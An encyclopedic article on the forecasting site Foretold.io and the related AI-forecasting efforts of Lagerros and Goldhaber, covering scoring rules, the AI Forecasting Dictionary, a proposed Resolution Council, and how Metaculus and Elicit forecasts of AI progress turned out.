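# Foretold.io and its AI forecasting questions

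## What Foretold was and how it worked

Foretold (Foretold.io) was an open-source website for recording and scoring forecasts. Ozzie Gooen built it from about 2018 to 2020. He had earlier made Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold a range of possible values with their probabilities. Gooen announced a semi-public beta version on 16 October 2019 in *Introducing Foretold.io*. The site was intended for readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, and people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Gooen started in 2019, later held the site. In June 2026, Gooen wrote in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would formally end Foretold, which had not worked for some time.

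Foretold left very little public record of forecasts about AI. It is connected to the subject mostly through the people around it. Jacob Lagerros helped Gooen design the product and its scoring. He also wrote AI questions with Ben Goldhaber, but the known database of those questions grew out of a section of Metaculus, another forecasting site. The research organisation Ought used its own tool, Elicit, to collect its public forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The best-documented exercise on Foretold itself was about economic history.

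### Questions, registries and markets

A forecasting question asks about something still unknown, in terms that allow someone to settle the answer later. "What will be the highest published score on a named test on 31 December?" is a better question than "Will AI improve quickly next year?", because two people could still disagree about the answer to the second after the year ends. Declaring the answer is called resolution, and nobody can score the forecasts until it happens. If a question turns out to have no fair answer, the person running it can cancel it.

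Foretold was a prediction registry where users posted questions, forecasters recorded their predictions, someone entered the answers, and the site calculated scores. It involved no trading, unlike a prediction market, where participants buy and sell contracts that pay out, say, $1 if an event happens. A contract price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%, and anyone who thinks the true chance is 80% has a reason to buy. One reason to do without trading was legal. *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, a LessWrong post, explains that prediction markets were often illegal or legally doubtful while forecasting tournaments were not, so most forecasting took place in tournaments.

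A registry has no market price to serve as the group's opinion, so it has to combine the individual forecasts into an aggregate forecast. The simplest method is to average them. If three people give an event chances of 50%, 60% and 85%, the aggregate is 65%.

### What the site could do

Gooen highlighted three features at launch. The first was the distribution forecast, which spreads probability over every possible value of a quantity. Most forecasting tools at the time accepted only yes-or-no answers, multiple-choice answers, or fairly simple distributions. On Foretold, a forecaster could type "5 to 20", which in Guesstimate's notation means a 90% chance that the true value lies between those numbers. The site converted this into a curve and stored it as a cumulative function, which gives the probability that the answer is at or below any given value.

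The curve could have any shape. This is useful for a question such as the year a technology will arrive, because a forecaster may think it will come either soon or after a long delay, and a single best guess would fall in the unlikely years in between. The developers noticed that forecasters tended to copy the group's aggregate and adjust it slightly, so they added a shorthand for mixing the aggregate with their own forecast.

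Foretold also had public and private communities, each with its own set of questions. A question's creator could move it between communities. Gooen had talked to several effective altruist organisations that made forecasts internally, nearly all of them in improvised Google Docs setups, and thought the lack of easy private groups was one of the main things holding them back.

The third feature was a programming interface, which the website itself also used. It let users run bots that made forecasts and received their own scores. Gooen described this feature as early work and hoped that people would eventually use it to post and resolve questions automatically, set up experiments and build dashboards. Because the code was open, researchers could also copy it and run a separate version of the site. The description published with the code also lists notebooks, which combined text with tables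 of quantities to forecast.

### From a posted question to a score

In the economic history experiment, for example, one question concerned the claim that Britain, before it industrialised, had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe had. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, took the claim from a book, rated its importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes making a first estimate of how likely it was to be right. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. Each entered a distribution from 0% to 100% and could add comments explaining it. They did not know which claims she would examine, so they had reason to take all of them seriously. The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand researched them. Her conclusions, also entered as distributions, became the answers.

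Few questions need an evaluator. A question about how many people will fill in a survey, for example, resolves as soon as the organisers publish the count. Van Nostrand was an evaluator, a person whose considered judgement serves as the answer when no such count exists.

Scoring was the last step. The usual starting point is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast that gave 100% to the right outcome scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. In base 2, the scores are as follows:

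| Probability given to what happened | Log score (base 2) |
|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 |
| 90% | −0.15 |
| 70% | −0.51 |
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 5% | −4.32 |
| 1% | −6.64 |

A forecaster who raises a prediction from 70% to 99% scores half a point more if the event occurs and almost five points less if it does not, because they gave the actual outcome a 1% chance instead of 30%.

The log score is also a proper scoring rule. *Scoring Rules*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines this as a rule under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. If someone believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or about −0.88. Reporting 90% lowers the expected score to about −1.10, and reporting 50% lowers it to −1.

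Distributions are harder to score, because any exact value of a continuous quantity has a probability of zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the standard solution, which is to take the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value (its probability density). Someone who spreads probability evenly between 0 and 10 has a curve of height 0.1 and scores about −3.3 in base 2 if the answer falls in that range. Spreading it evenly between 4 and 6 is riskier. The height is 0.5 and the score is −1 if the answer falls inside, but the loss has no limit if it falls outside. Averaging these two curves gives an aggregate that scores about −1.7 when the answer lies between 4 and 6, and about −4.3 elsewhere between 0 and 10. The average therefore keeps much of the benefit of the narrow forecast and avoids its unlimited loss. To prevent extreme losses, Metaculus adds a small uniform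 height to every curve.

A score of this kind can rise above 0, as Metaculus points out, because a narrow enough curve is taller than 1. Foretold's rule cannot have been quite the same, because its perfect score was 0. The second part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the write-up of the Van Nostrand experiment, calls it "a version of the logarithmic scoring rule" and compares its scores to those for yes-or-no forecasts. A score of −0.5 is like making a correct forecast with 70% confidence, and a score of about −4 is like seeing an event happen after rating it around 5% likely. Those figures fit base-2 logarithms; natural logarithms would give −0.36 and −3.0.

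When the answer is a distribution, one well-known rule has the same maximum score as Foretold's. It takes the average log height of the forecaster's curve, weighted by the evaluator's distribution, and subtracts the score the evaluator's own curve would earn by the same method. The result is 0 if the two curves match and negative if they differ. Foretold's rule may well have taken this form, but this is inferred from the maximum score, not taken from a documented formula. Lagerros (2019) published a derivation of the actual rule and a tutorial on it in *Foretold scoring* in the ten days before the launch.

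In the experiment, forecasters received a base sum for taking part, plus a bonus proportional to how far their scores exceeded the aggregate's, with more weight on important questions. A forecaster who just repeated the group's opinion could therefore have an excellent log score and earn no bonus.

### Who paid for it, and why

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work intended to improve humanity's long-run prospects, gave Gooen $20,000 and later another $70,000. The fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on that spring's grants, lists the $70,000 for "building infrastructure for the future of effective forecasting efforts". By the launch in October, Gooen had spent around $25,000 of the $90,000 total, mostly on programming and design.

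Gooen had asked for the $70,000 mainly to hire a software engineer. Gooen wrote in the application that user tests had begun and that members of several organisations wanted to use Foretold once it had certain features. Gooen also expected that handling a thousand or more active questions at once would require new ideas in both the interface and the underlying system. A smaller part of the plan was Ken, a project to help organisations keep private databases of structured facts. Gooen proposed to judge short-term progress by user activity and votes on LessWrong.

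Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, argued that people trying to improve the long-term future were confused about which problems needed solving and even about what would count as progress. They therefore needed ways for many people to work on a problem together and record what they found. Habryka thought better online platforms could help a good deal at little cost, and regarded Guesstimate as evidence that Gooen could build one well. Forecasting looked especially promising to Habryka because of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Habryka summarised as showing that a simple prediction platform could outperform government institutions such as the CIA.

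In the same write-up, Habryka called a lack of users the biggest concern about Gooen's work and about similar platforms. PredictionBook, an earlier site for recording predictions, had struggled to find users, and Guesstimate had faltered because potential customers in industry showed little interest. The grant went ahead anyway, partly because Habryka expected many failures before a platform succeeded, and partly because the Good Judgment Project, which grew out of Tetlock's research, had shown that a forecasting site could attract steady users. Gooen's habit of publishing ideas also meant that others could build on them if Foretold failed.

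### First uses and the comparison with Metaculus

By the launch, people had used Foretold for personal questions, a few small experiments and internal group predictions at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Gooen had begun research on forecasting there in 2018, according to QURI's timeline. A tournament on the results of the upcoming effective altruism survey was under way, with cash prizes in two rounds. Newcomers could also join public communities on Apple's products and share price, on predictions that the blogger Scott Alexander had made for 2019, on the votes that LessWrong posts would receive, and on Van Nostrand's verdicts. Neither the tournament nor these communities were about AI. The institute's staff may have asked one another AI questions in private communities, which were designed to be hidden from outsiders.

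Forecasters also used Foretold in the spring of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The May issue of Nuño Sempere's *Forecasting Newsletter* (2020) described a tool for drawing a distribution by hand and sending it to Foretold. Sempere had added the tool for the forecasters of Epidemic Forecasting, a group that advised governments on the course of the disease.

Foretold's obvious rival, Metaculus, received the same sum, $70,000, in the April 2019 round, but it already had about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions. When a reader of the launch announcement asked how the two sites differed, Gooen named the three features described above and added that everyone with access to a Foretold community could see all its predictions, whereas Metaculus hid them. This could be an advantage or a drawback, depending on how a group worked. Private groups do seem to have been a difference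 at the time, since Metaculus listed them in its application to the fund among the things it wanted money to build.

Gooen declined to list all the differences between Foretold and Metaculus because both sites were changing and the maker of one of them might be biased. More broadly, Foretold was for trying out methods, while Metaculus offered a single, polished way of working through one long list of questions. Gooen advised anyone interested in those questions to forecast them on Metaculus. In another discussion, Gooen said Foretold was mainly meant for experiments and projects with 2 to 100 forecasters. Gooen conceded that it suited quick personal predictions less well, because questions for a group need careful wording and are awkward to change once people have answered them.

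Gooen acknowledged that the communities did little to steer forecasters towards one central set of valuable questions. Anyone who wanted a crowd's opinion on AI would have had to recruit the forecasters themselves. Metaculus already had a crowd, and by the spring of 2019, as the Long-Term Future Fund noted, the Metaculus team was helping Lagerros and Goldhaber set up a private version of its site devoted to AI.

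## How the AI questions were written and how they were to be resolved

Lagerros and Goldhaber worked on Metaculus AI, the AI section of Metaculus, through their company, Parallel Forecast (Parallel). In 2019 they wrote that they kept running into the same problem there, which was that important questions about AI tend to be too vague to score and precise ones often fail to capture what matters. Forecasters use the word "operationalisation" for turning a vague uncertainty into a question with a checkable answer.

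Their example was "take-off", the period in which AI goes from modest effects to transforming the world. "Will there be a slow take-off?" is an important question, but two people could watch the same events and answer it differently. A more precise version asks whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Economic statistics could settle that, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. But the answer may be far in the future, where nobody knows whether ordinary forecasting methods help. Their third version asked whether, by the end of 2020, a program would play the video game StarCraft II at least as well as DeepMind's AlphaStar while using less than $10,000 of publicly available computing power. Forecasters could work on that question straight away, but it is only loosely related to the speed of take-off.

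Lagerros and Goldhaber also expected AI forecasting to need many questions, each of which could take many hours to write and test. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had about 140 articles in its archive. Lagerros and Goldhaber assumed that the group needed ten times as many, and that each article contained 1 to 30 uncertain claims worth forecasting. That gives 1,400 to 42,000 claims, whereas the Good Judgment Project had answered roughly 500 questions in four years. The estimate is crude, but even the low end explains why they wanted definitions and procedures that writers could reuse.

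### Six ways a question can fail

Lagerros and Goldhaber found the same faults in most earlier public sets of AI questions and in many of their own.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A term has several meanings. | "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) |
| Underspecification | The conditions do not cover every possible outcome. | The answer is "yes" if a journal article finds that speech recognition software beats humans. An article then finds that it wins in staff meetings and loses in most other settings. |
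| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the intention. | The question is whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. The US government takes over General Motors to rescue its car business, and the company happens to have a self-driving car division. |
| Trivial pathway | The answer depends mainly on something beside the point. | The question is when a program without hard-coded knowledge will beat people at the game Angry Birds. Hardly anyone is trying to build one. |
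| Badly chosen threshold | A number in the question leaves almost no uncertainty, or the wrong kind. | "Will global investment in AI research be below $100 trillion in 2021?" |
| Reward for misreporting | Forecasters do best by entering something they do not believe. | "Will the world end in 2024?" Nobody could collect a reward for a correct "yes", so the lowest permitted number is the best entry. |

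A proper scoring rule does not fix the last problem, because it rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster is still around to receive the score.

A question with a trivial pathway can be perfectly clear and still tell its readers little. Lagerros and Goldhaber connected this fault with a test by the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute. Let E stand for an important event happening or nearly happening, and Y for someone reaching the target named in the question. A good indicator satisfies two conditions:

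P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1

A target should be one that nobody reaches while the event is still far off and that somebody almost certainly reaches once the event is close. A target that developers can hit with a trick fails the first condition. Angry Birds fails the second, because AI could master the physical reasoning involved without anyone applying it to the game.

Suppose someone gives E a 20% chance, and both probabilities in Dafoe's test are 95%. News that a developer has hit the target should raise the 20% to about 83%, and news that everyone has missed it should lower it to about 1%. If the indicator is noisy, and developers hit it half the time when E is true and 30% of the time when E is false, the same news moves the 20% only to 29% or 15%.

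Dafoe listed other requirements. Targets should have a real chance of being either hit or missed in the near term, since forecasters learn most from events with odds close to 50%. Success on short-range questions should also indicate success on long-range ones, though this is hard to check in advance.

### The Dictionary

The first remedy was the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a free set of definitions that question writers could cite instead of writing their own. Parallel explained that Lagerros and Goldhaber made it with users of Metaculus AI. Funding came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. A definition only had to pick out some natural category that forecasters could use, and they did not seek a consensus among AI researchers.

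Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* lists 24 entries, most of them with examples and counterexamples. Under its definition, a job is "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. For an employee who costs $50,000 a year, a machine costing $500 million a year would meet this limit, so the term covers jobs that no firm would yet want to automate. Lagerros and Goldhaber counted elevator operators as automatable in 2019, but not ambulance drivers or epidemiologists. According to a note, self-driving trucks that cannot load or unload would make most freight driving automatable, but not driving for a home-moving company.

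Even this entry is ambiguous, because the six months of training could apply to either the machine or the employee. "Job" has a separate entry that refers to the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That list changes over time and had no category for data scientists in 2019.

Definitions can also change after people have made forecasts with them, so writers could end a question with a tag such as ai-dict-v0.3.0 to fix which edition of the Dictionary applied. Parallel's *Guidelines* allowed a tag without a number, which meant the latest stable edition and left forecasters with the risk that a definition would change. Parallel still called version 0.3.0 unstable, so at that point there was no stable edition for such a tag to refer to. Writers who wanted a different meaning for a word in the Dictionary marked the word with a caret (^) to warn forecasters.

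"AGI" has no entry among the 24, although several entries rely on it. Parallel's *Open Problems* sets out the options of numbering the competing definitions, choosing one, arranging them in a tree, or dropping the word in favour of narrower terms. Definitions with adjustable numbers caused similar trouble, because different numbers can describe a very different world. One sample definition of "high-level machine intelligence", from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, requires a computer system to outperform the median-skilled employee in 95% of occupations, with the same limits on training and cost as above. Parallel considered a notation like HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), which would let writers state their own numbers.

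### The question database and the Resolution Council

Lagerros and Goldhaber also released a database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed resolution conditions, for any forecasting project to use. Several of the questions already had forecasts on Metaculus AI, but no known source shows that the series appeared on Foretold. Some questions came from other projects, such as the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, and the two often spent much time tightening them. In a column called "Robustness", they estimated how well each question avoided the faults in the table overall.

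Better wording cannot settle every case, so Lagerros and Goldhaber created the AI Forecasting Resolution Council for the rest. Its members would be volunteers with a technical background in AI. Lagerros and Goldhaber intended the council for four kinds of question.

Counterfactual questions ask what someone could have built. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2000 that, by 2020, a program would learn to play the board game Othello better than any human just by playing against itself. AlphaZero's design, which learned chess and Go this way, would very probably have worked for Othello too. Nobody built the Othello program, so the forecast fails on a strict reading. The council would instead consider whether someone with 2020 technology and stated resources could have built it, and would answer "yes" if it was more than 95% confident.

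Similarity questions compare results on different tests. If researchers moved to a new version of the video game Dota 2, for example, the council would decide whether a program's results there matched those of OpenAI Five, which played the earlier version. Definition questions concern what a term covers, such as how much "reward shaping" (extra guidance built into the training signal) a program can have before it no longer counts as learning from first principles.

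Valuation questions ask forecasters to predict what someone's opinion will be at a later date. One example was how plausible iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training advanced AI safely, would seem to a particular evaluator in three years. Lagerros and Goldhaber thought such questions would work only if the underlying matter was easier to forecast than the evaluator's opinion, and if the opinion reflected something important. The economic history experiment on Foretold tested this kind of question with a single evaluator.

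The council was to start with at least five members from different organisations and technical fields. They would meet about once a quarter and settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Their verdicts would go into the Dictionary as a guide for later cases.

Majority voting can produce odd verdicts when the threshold is 95%. Suppose each member votes "yes" only if their own estimate reaches 95%. The verdict is then "yes" if three members say 96% and two say 20%, an average of 66%, but "no" if all five say 94%.

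Any forecasting project could apply for a verdict. Applicants used Parallel's form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, to give the exact wording of their request, which their forecasters also had to know, and the date by which they needed an answer. Parallel promised to reply within a week on whether the council could take the case. No verdict from the council is known. Parallel planned to list only public requests on its website, so the council could have given a verdict for an organisation's internal use without a public record.

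### Would a neural network pass a mathematics exam?

One question in the database was whether a neural model would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. Lagerros and Goldhaber admitted that it seemed to have several of their six faults, but rated its robustness "high" because its detailed conditions allowed three ways for it to resolve as "yes".

The question came from *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, a 2019 paper by Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind. They had a computer generate school-level problems in areas such as algebra, arithmetic and probability, with two million training questions of each type. They then tested several neural networks on two sets of problems. The interpolation set contained new problems of the types in the training data. The extrapolation set contained problems that went beyond the range of the training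 data, for example with larger numbers or more terms to add. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one character for character.

The best network was a Transformer, the design behind modern language models. It scored 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation. Saxton and colleagues also gave it 40 questions from real exams for British 16-year-olds, leaving out those with graphs, tables or other figures. It answered 14 correctly, or 35%, which they compared to an E grade.

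The most direct way for the question to resolve "yes" was a credible report that a neural model had scored at least 70% on the paper's "task suite". Saxton and colleagues used that term for the generated problems, so the 35% score on real exams does not count. If the interpolation score is enough, a model had already reached 70% before Lagerros and Goldhaber wrote the question. The Transformer was 20 points short on extrapolation, so it had not passed if a model needed 70% on both interpolation and extrapolation.

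Saxton and colleagues averaged each set separately, so there was no official combined score to decide between these readings. The midpoint of the two scores is 63%. An average across all the problem types in both sets would reach 70% only if at least 77% of those types were interpolation. The announcement would probably have counted as credible, since a preprint with working examples of a system's output qualifies under the Dictionary's entry for a credible technical announcement.

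The council could also resolve the question by finding it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent lab could build such a model if it tried. Under the interpolation reading, the council had nothing left to judge, because DeepMind had built one. Under the more demanding readings, it would have had good reason to hesitate. One trained Transformer correctly answered 68 when asked to calculate 17 × 4, but answered 69 when the question lacked its final full stop. It could correctly add as many as six 1s, but gave 6 as the sum of seven. Saxton and colleagues thought a network might eventually excel at unseen exams if its training data followed the syllabus and it could read graphics, but they were far from 95% certain.

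The last way to reach a "yes" was for the council to judge, again with 95% confidence, that a result on a different benchmark was equally impressive. MATH, a set of competition problems, would have been an obvious candidate, but the best accuracy on it was only about 7% in August 2021. That figure does not support a "yes", but it also does not prove that models would have failed an ordinary exam, because MATH problems are much harder than school exercises.

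No official resolution of this highly rated but ambiguous question is known. Read literally, it should have resolved "yes", because a model's interpolation score had passed the threshold before forecasting began. Forecasters who assumed that the writers meant something still uncertain could reasonably have required 70% on extrapolation or on a real exam. On that reading, Saxton and colleagues' results would have meant "no", unless a later model or the council changed the answer.

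### Forecasting the judges

The council would have protected forecasters who, for example, correctly foresaw AI's progress in mathematics but could otherwise lose points because researchers had moved to another test. But forecasters would also have had to predict the council members' decisions, as well as the technology's progress.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab could build the required model by the deadline. The council might say "yes" in only 70% of the cases where this is true, because 95% confidence is a high bar, and in 5% of the cases where it is false. The chance of a "yes" verdict is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%. An honest forecaster should enter 44%, but readers would be wrong to take this as the chance that the technology will exist.

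Experts can also be wrong in the same direction. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of progress on the MATH benchmark. A Google model scored 50% the following year, far more than the forecasters expected. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalled that he and the experts he had spoken to had also underestimated progress. A council drawn from the same field might have been slow to agree that a lab could build something nobody had built yet.

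Operationalising questions still took a lot of effort four years after the Dictionary. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) mentioned that fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five operationalisations of "human-level AGI". Instead of choosing a single definition, question writers can ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index, though Sempere warned that this takes more resources and can be dull for forecasters. Sempere also discussed asking people to predict another group's future forecast, but objected that this "adds layers of indirection". Asking forecasters to predict what a council will decide raises much the same difficulty.

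Even so, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, revived the idea of a resolution council. Many of its questions resolve to a council's best estimate of a quantity, such as the computing power used in the largest training run or the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models. Asking for an estimate avoids the 95% threshold, but forecasters still have to predict the council's judgment. The list also includes a question about the risk of extinction from much larger training runs, with a note that a council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024), a question series that opened in January, builds on AI questions that the consultancy Arb Research identified, apparently the same list.

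By 2026, AI systems could do much of the work of writing and resolving forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked the drafts for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution, and 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. The process took less than a week and produced slightly more questions than the low end of Lagerros and Goldhaber's estimate of how many AI forecasting might need.

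Three AI agents then looked up each answer, and a fourth, running on a different model, gave its own answer to the 131 questions they disagreed on. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found 4 wrong. Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 4% of their questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Their error range was 1.1% to 8.4%, so the advantage over Metaculus is uncertain. FutureSearch, the company behind the system, also pointed to repeated disputes over how questions were resolved on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi.

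These questions were mostly about politics, economics and law, and all were due to resolve within about three months. Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if an agent was very certain that another agent could resolve it from the web. This filter works well for events that leave a public record, but it would probably have removed most of the questions Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted to bring to their council, such as whether someone could have built a program that nobody tried to build.

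## What the AI forecasts said and how they turned out

Foretold has no known public AI questions with forecasts, and the April 2020 issue of the *Forecasting Newsletter* listed none in its news about the site. The surviving AI forecasts from the same circle of people come from Metaculus AI, the main Metaculus site and Elicit.

### How fast would the largest training runs grow?

Forecasters on Metaculus AI did some of their work in groups. Metaculus' *Team meetings* (2019) lists online calls that spring on subjects such as what OpenAI's Dota 2 matches implied for AGI timelines, with Lagerros and Goldhaber as the contacts. In a workshop from about the same time, forecasters spent an hour on three linked questions about computing power. They listed ambiguities in the wording, wrote down first estimates, worked in a shared document for half an hour and then forecast again.

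The three questions were whether the size of the largest training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single system, would grow less than 2-fold, 8-fold or 32-fold over some two-year interval before 2024. Forecasters at the workshop thought this record had been growing about tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years, so a "yes" to any of the questions meant a marked slowdown.

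Growing 32-fold in 24 months takes five doublings, or one every 4.8 months, which is about 5.7-fold growth per year. The 8-fold version takes three doublings, or one every eight months.

The community forecast for the 32-fold question does not appear to survive, but individual estimates do. Most participants began between 60% and 90% for "yes". By the end, one had moved from 85% to 90%, and Lagerros had settled on 80%.

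The participants had good reason to expect a "yes", because the record had grown 32-fold in only one or two of the five two-year periods they examined between 2012 and 2018. Two separate two-year intervals could still fit before 2024. If each had a 40% chance of such growth, the chance that both would reach 32-fold is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, which leaves 84% for "yes". With a 20% chance per interval, "yes" rises to 96%. Counting overlapping intervals can only raise these figures, but the calculation assumes that growth in one interval is independent of growth in the next.

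A forecaster with the username Datscilly instead used a default scenario in which computing power per dollar and spending on the largest projects would each double every year, so the computing power used by those projects would grow fourfold a year. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later found that growth in the computing power used to train frontier models slowed around 2018 and has since been about fourfold a year.

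Fourfold growth a year is 16-fold in two years, half the 32-fold the question required. Over six years it is about 4,100-fold, whereas three consecutive intervals of 32-fold growth would have produced almost 33,000-fold. At least one interval must therefore have fallen short, so the answer is "yes". Epoch AI also found faster growth, up to ninefold a year, among notable language models. But after the largest language models caught up with the rest of the field in mid-2020, their growth slowed to about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years, which is still below 32-fold.

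No official resolution is known. If the answer was "yes", Datscilly's 60% would get a log score of −0.74 and Lagerros's 80% would get −0.32. Datscilly would have scored worse for being less confident, despite having the most accurate growth rate. The 8-fold and 2-fold versions are harder to settle from a trend that averages 16-fold, because the answer depends on the dates of individual record runs.

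Those dates also affect the 32-fold version, which is why Lagerros and Goldhaber later used it as an example of a trivial pathway. If each record run were 20 times larger than the last and a new one appeared every 18 months, growth would average more than sevenfold a year, above the 5.7-fold required. Yet some two-year intervals would contain only one new record and show only 20-fold growth. A forecaster could get the question right by studying the gaps between announcements and learn little about chips or budgets.

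### Five resolved questions from the main site

At least one Metaculus AI question, about laws requiring human-like AI systems to identify themselves, was copied to the main Metaculus site. The five resolved questions below also come from the main site, and none is known to be in Lagerros and Goldhaber's database of 76 questions.

Metaculus opened two AI forecasting questions in 2019. *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (Metaculus, 2019) set a threshold of about 6 × 10²³ operations for a training run. The other (Metaculus, 2019) asked when the odds Metaculus forecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 would either halve or double.

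The other three questions, from a tournament called Forecasting AI Progress, were about what the best scores on standard tests would be in June 2021. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be* (2020) covered SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2020) covered SQuAD2.0, which tests whether a system can answer questions about a passage and recognise those that the passage does not answer. Metaculus (2020) also asked how often the best system's first guess would be right on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

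| Question on the main Metaculus site | Community forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will a training run use about 6 × 10²³ operations before the end of 2019? | 70% (closed March 2019) | No |
| When will the crowd's odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100 halve or double? | Median of 11 November 2022 (opened August 2019) | 1 March 2020 |
| Best SuperGLUE score in June 2021 | 90.5 (closed February 2021) | 90.4 |
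| Best SQuAD2.0 exact-match score in June 2021 | 90.8 (closed February 2021) | 90.9 |
| Best ImageNet first-guess accuracy in June 2021 | 86.6% (closed February 2021) | 86.8% |

The first question was the clearest miss, since a 70% forecast for something that doesn't happen gets a log score of −1.74. Its threshold equals about 7,000 petaflop/s-days, the unit that forecasters on Metaculus AI used. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. In the spring of 2019, some of those forecasters estimated that DeepMind's AlphaStar had already used 10,000 to 28,000 petaflop/s-days. If those estimates had been right, the question should have resolved "yes".

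The "no" answer is also relevant to the 32-fold question. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, held the record in late 2017 at about 1,800 petaflop/s-days. If no run passed 7,000 by the end of 2019, the record grew less than fourfold in roughly two years. That interval began before the question opened, so it might not count under a strict reading, but it supports Epoch AI's finding of a slowdown around 2018.

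The catastrophe question was about when Metaculus forecasters' odds of an AI catastrophe would halve or double. The forecasters gave a 38% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 29% chance that AI would be the cause if one did, which multiplies to 11%. Halving or doubling the odds meant reaching about 6% or 20%. The 26 people who forecast the date gave only a one-in-four chance that this would happen before 10 September 2020. It happened six months before then, so they had overestimated how stable the Metaculus crowd's view of AI risk was.

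The three test scores were all within 0.2 points of the forecast. However, the forecasters were predicting only four months ahead, which limits how much a record can rise. It is hard to say how much skill these forecasts needed without knowing how well a simple rule, such as "the current record will stand", would have scored.

The forecasts look less accurate in a larger sample. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) examined the tournament after 69 of its 111 questions had resolved, and Open Philanthropy (2023), which funded the work, published the same analysis on its own site. The analysis found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power. The missed forecast on training operations fits that pattern, as does Steinhardt's experience with the MATH benchmark.

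Earlier reviews had reached mixed conclusions. *Takeaways* describes a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. A March 2023 review found that Metaculus did worse on some AI questions than on its questions as a whole. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 of its resolved AI questions, in which its forecasts were significantly better than chance, though that is a low bar.

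### AGI timelines in Elicit

Ought collected its forecasts in Elicit, and no known source shows that any of them were on Foretold. In 2020, Ought used its forecasting software, Ergo, to win a Metaculus tournament on the COVID-19 outbreak in El Paso County, Texas. It then partnered with Metaculus and developed Elicit. On Metaforecast, a forecast search tool that QURI launched later, Elicit's questions had one star out of five for reliability, Foretold's had two, and Metaculus's had two to four depending on how many people had answered them. These ratings were the opinions of volunteers who knew the sites, not measurements of accuracy.

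Ought's best-known exercise was a 2020 discussion on LessWrong in which 14 people drew distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive. Ought combined them, giving more weight to comments with more votes. The aggregate's most likely date was 2 November 2033, but its long tail put the median at 20 June 2047. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

Participants who thought existing methods would be enough to reach AGI, perhaps with larger successors to the language model GPT-3, typically expected it between 2023 and 2033. Those who thought AGI needed fundamental breakthroughs expected it between 2035 and 2060. Others gave some probability to AGI arriving after 2100 or not at all, because the problem proves too hard, people decide not to build it, or a catastrophe prevents it.

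At least two participants, Ben Pace of LessWrong and the machine learning researcher Ethan Perez, changed their forecasts in the discussion, and several others did so elsewhere. Ought thought the format had helped because people attached probabilities to particular assumptions, which made it easy to find the source of a disagreement. Pace, for example, had given a 30% chance that the world would reach a stable state that prevented AGI before 2100. Participants could also see whether their own curves were unusually narrow and how many others took the scaling of GPT-3 seriously.

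Perez would have moved further if Elicit had made it easy to average forecasts. Ought then calculated an average, giving 25% weight to Perez's scenario of AGI from current methods, 60% to Datscilly's forecast, limited to dates before 2100, and 15% to AGI arriving after 2100 or never. This moved Perez's median from 2046 to 2040. Perez thought the result represented the updated view better, but worried that it counted some scenarios twice, since Datscilly's forecast may already have allowed for AGI from current methods.

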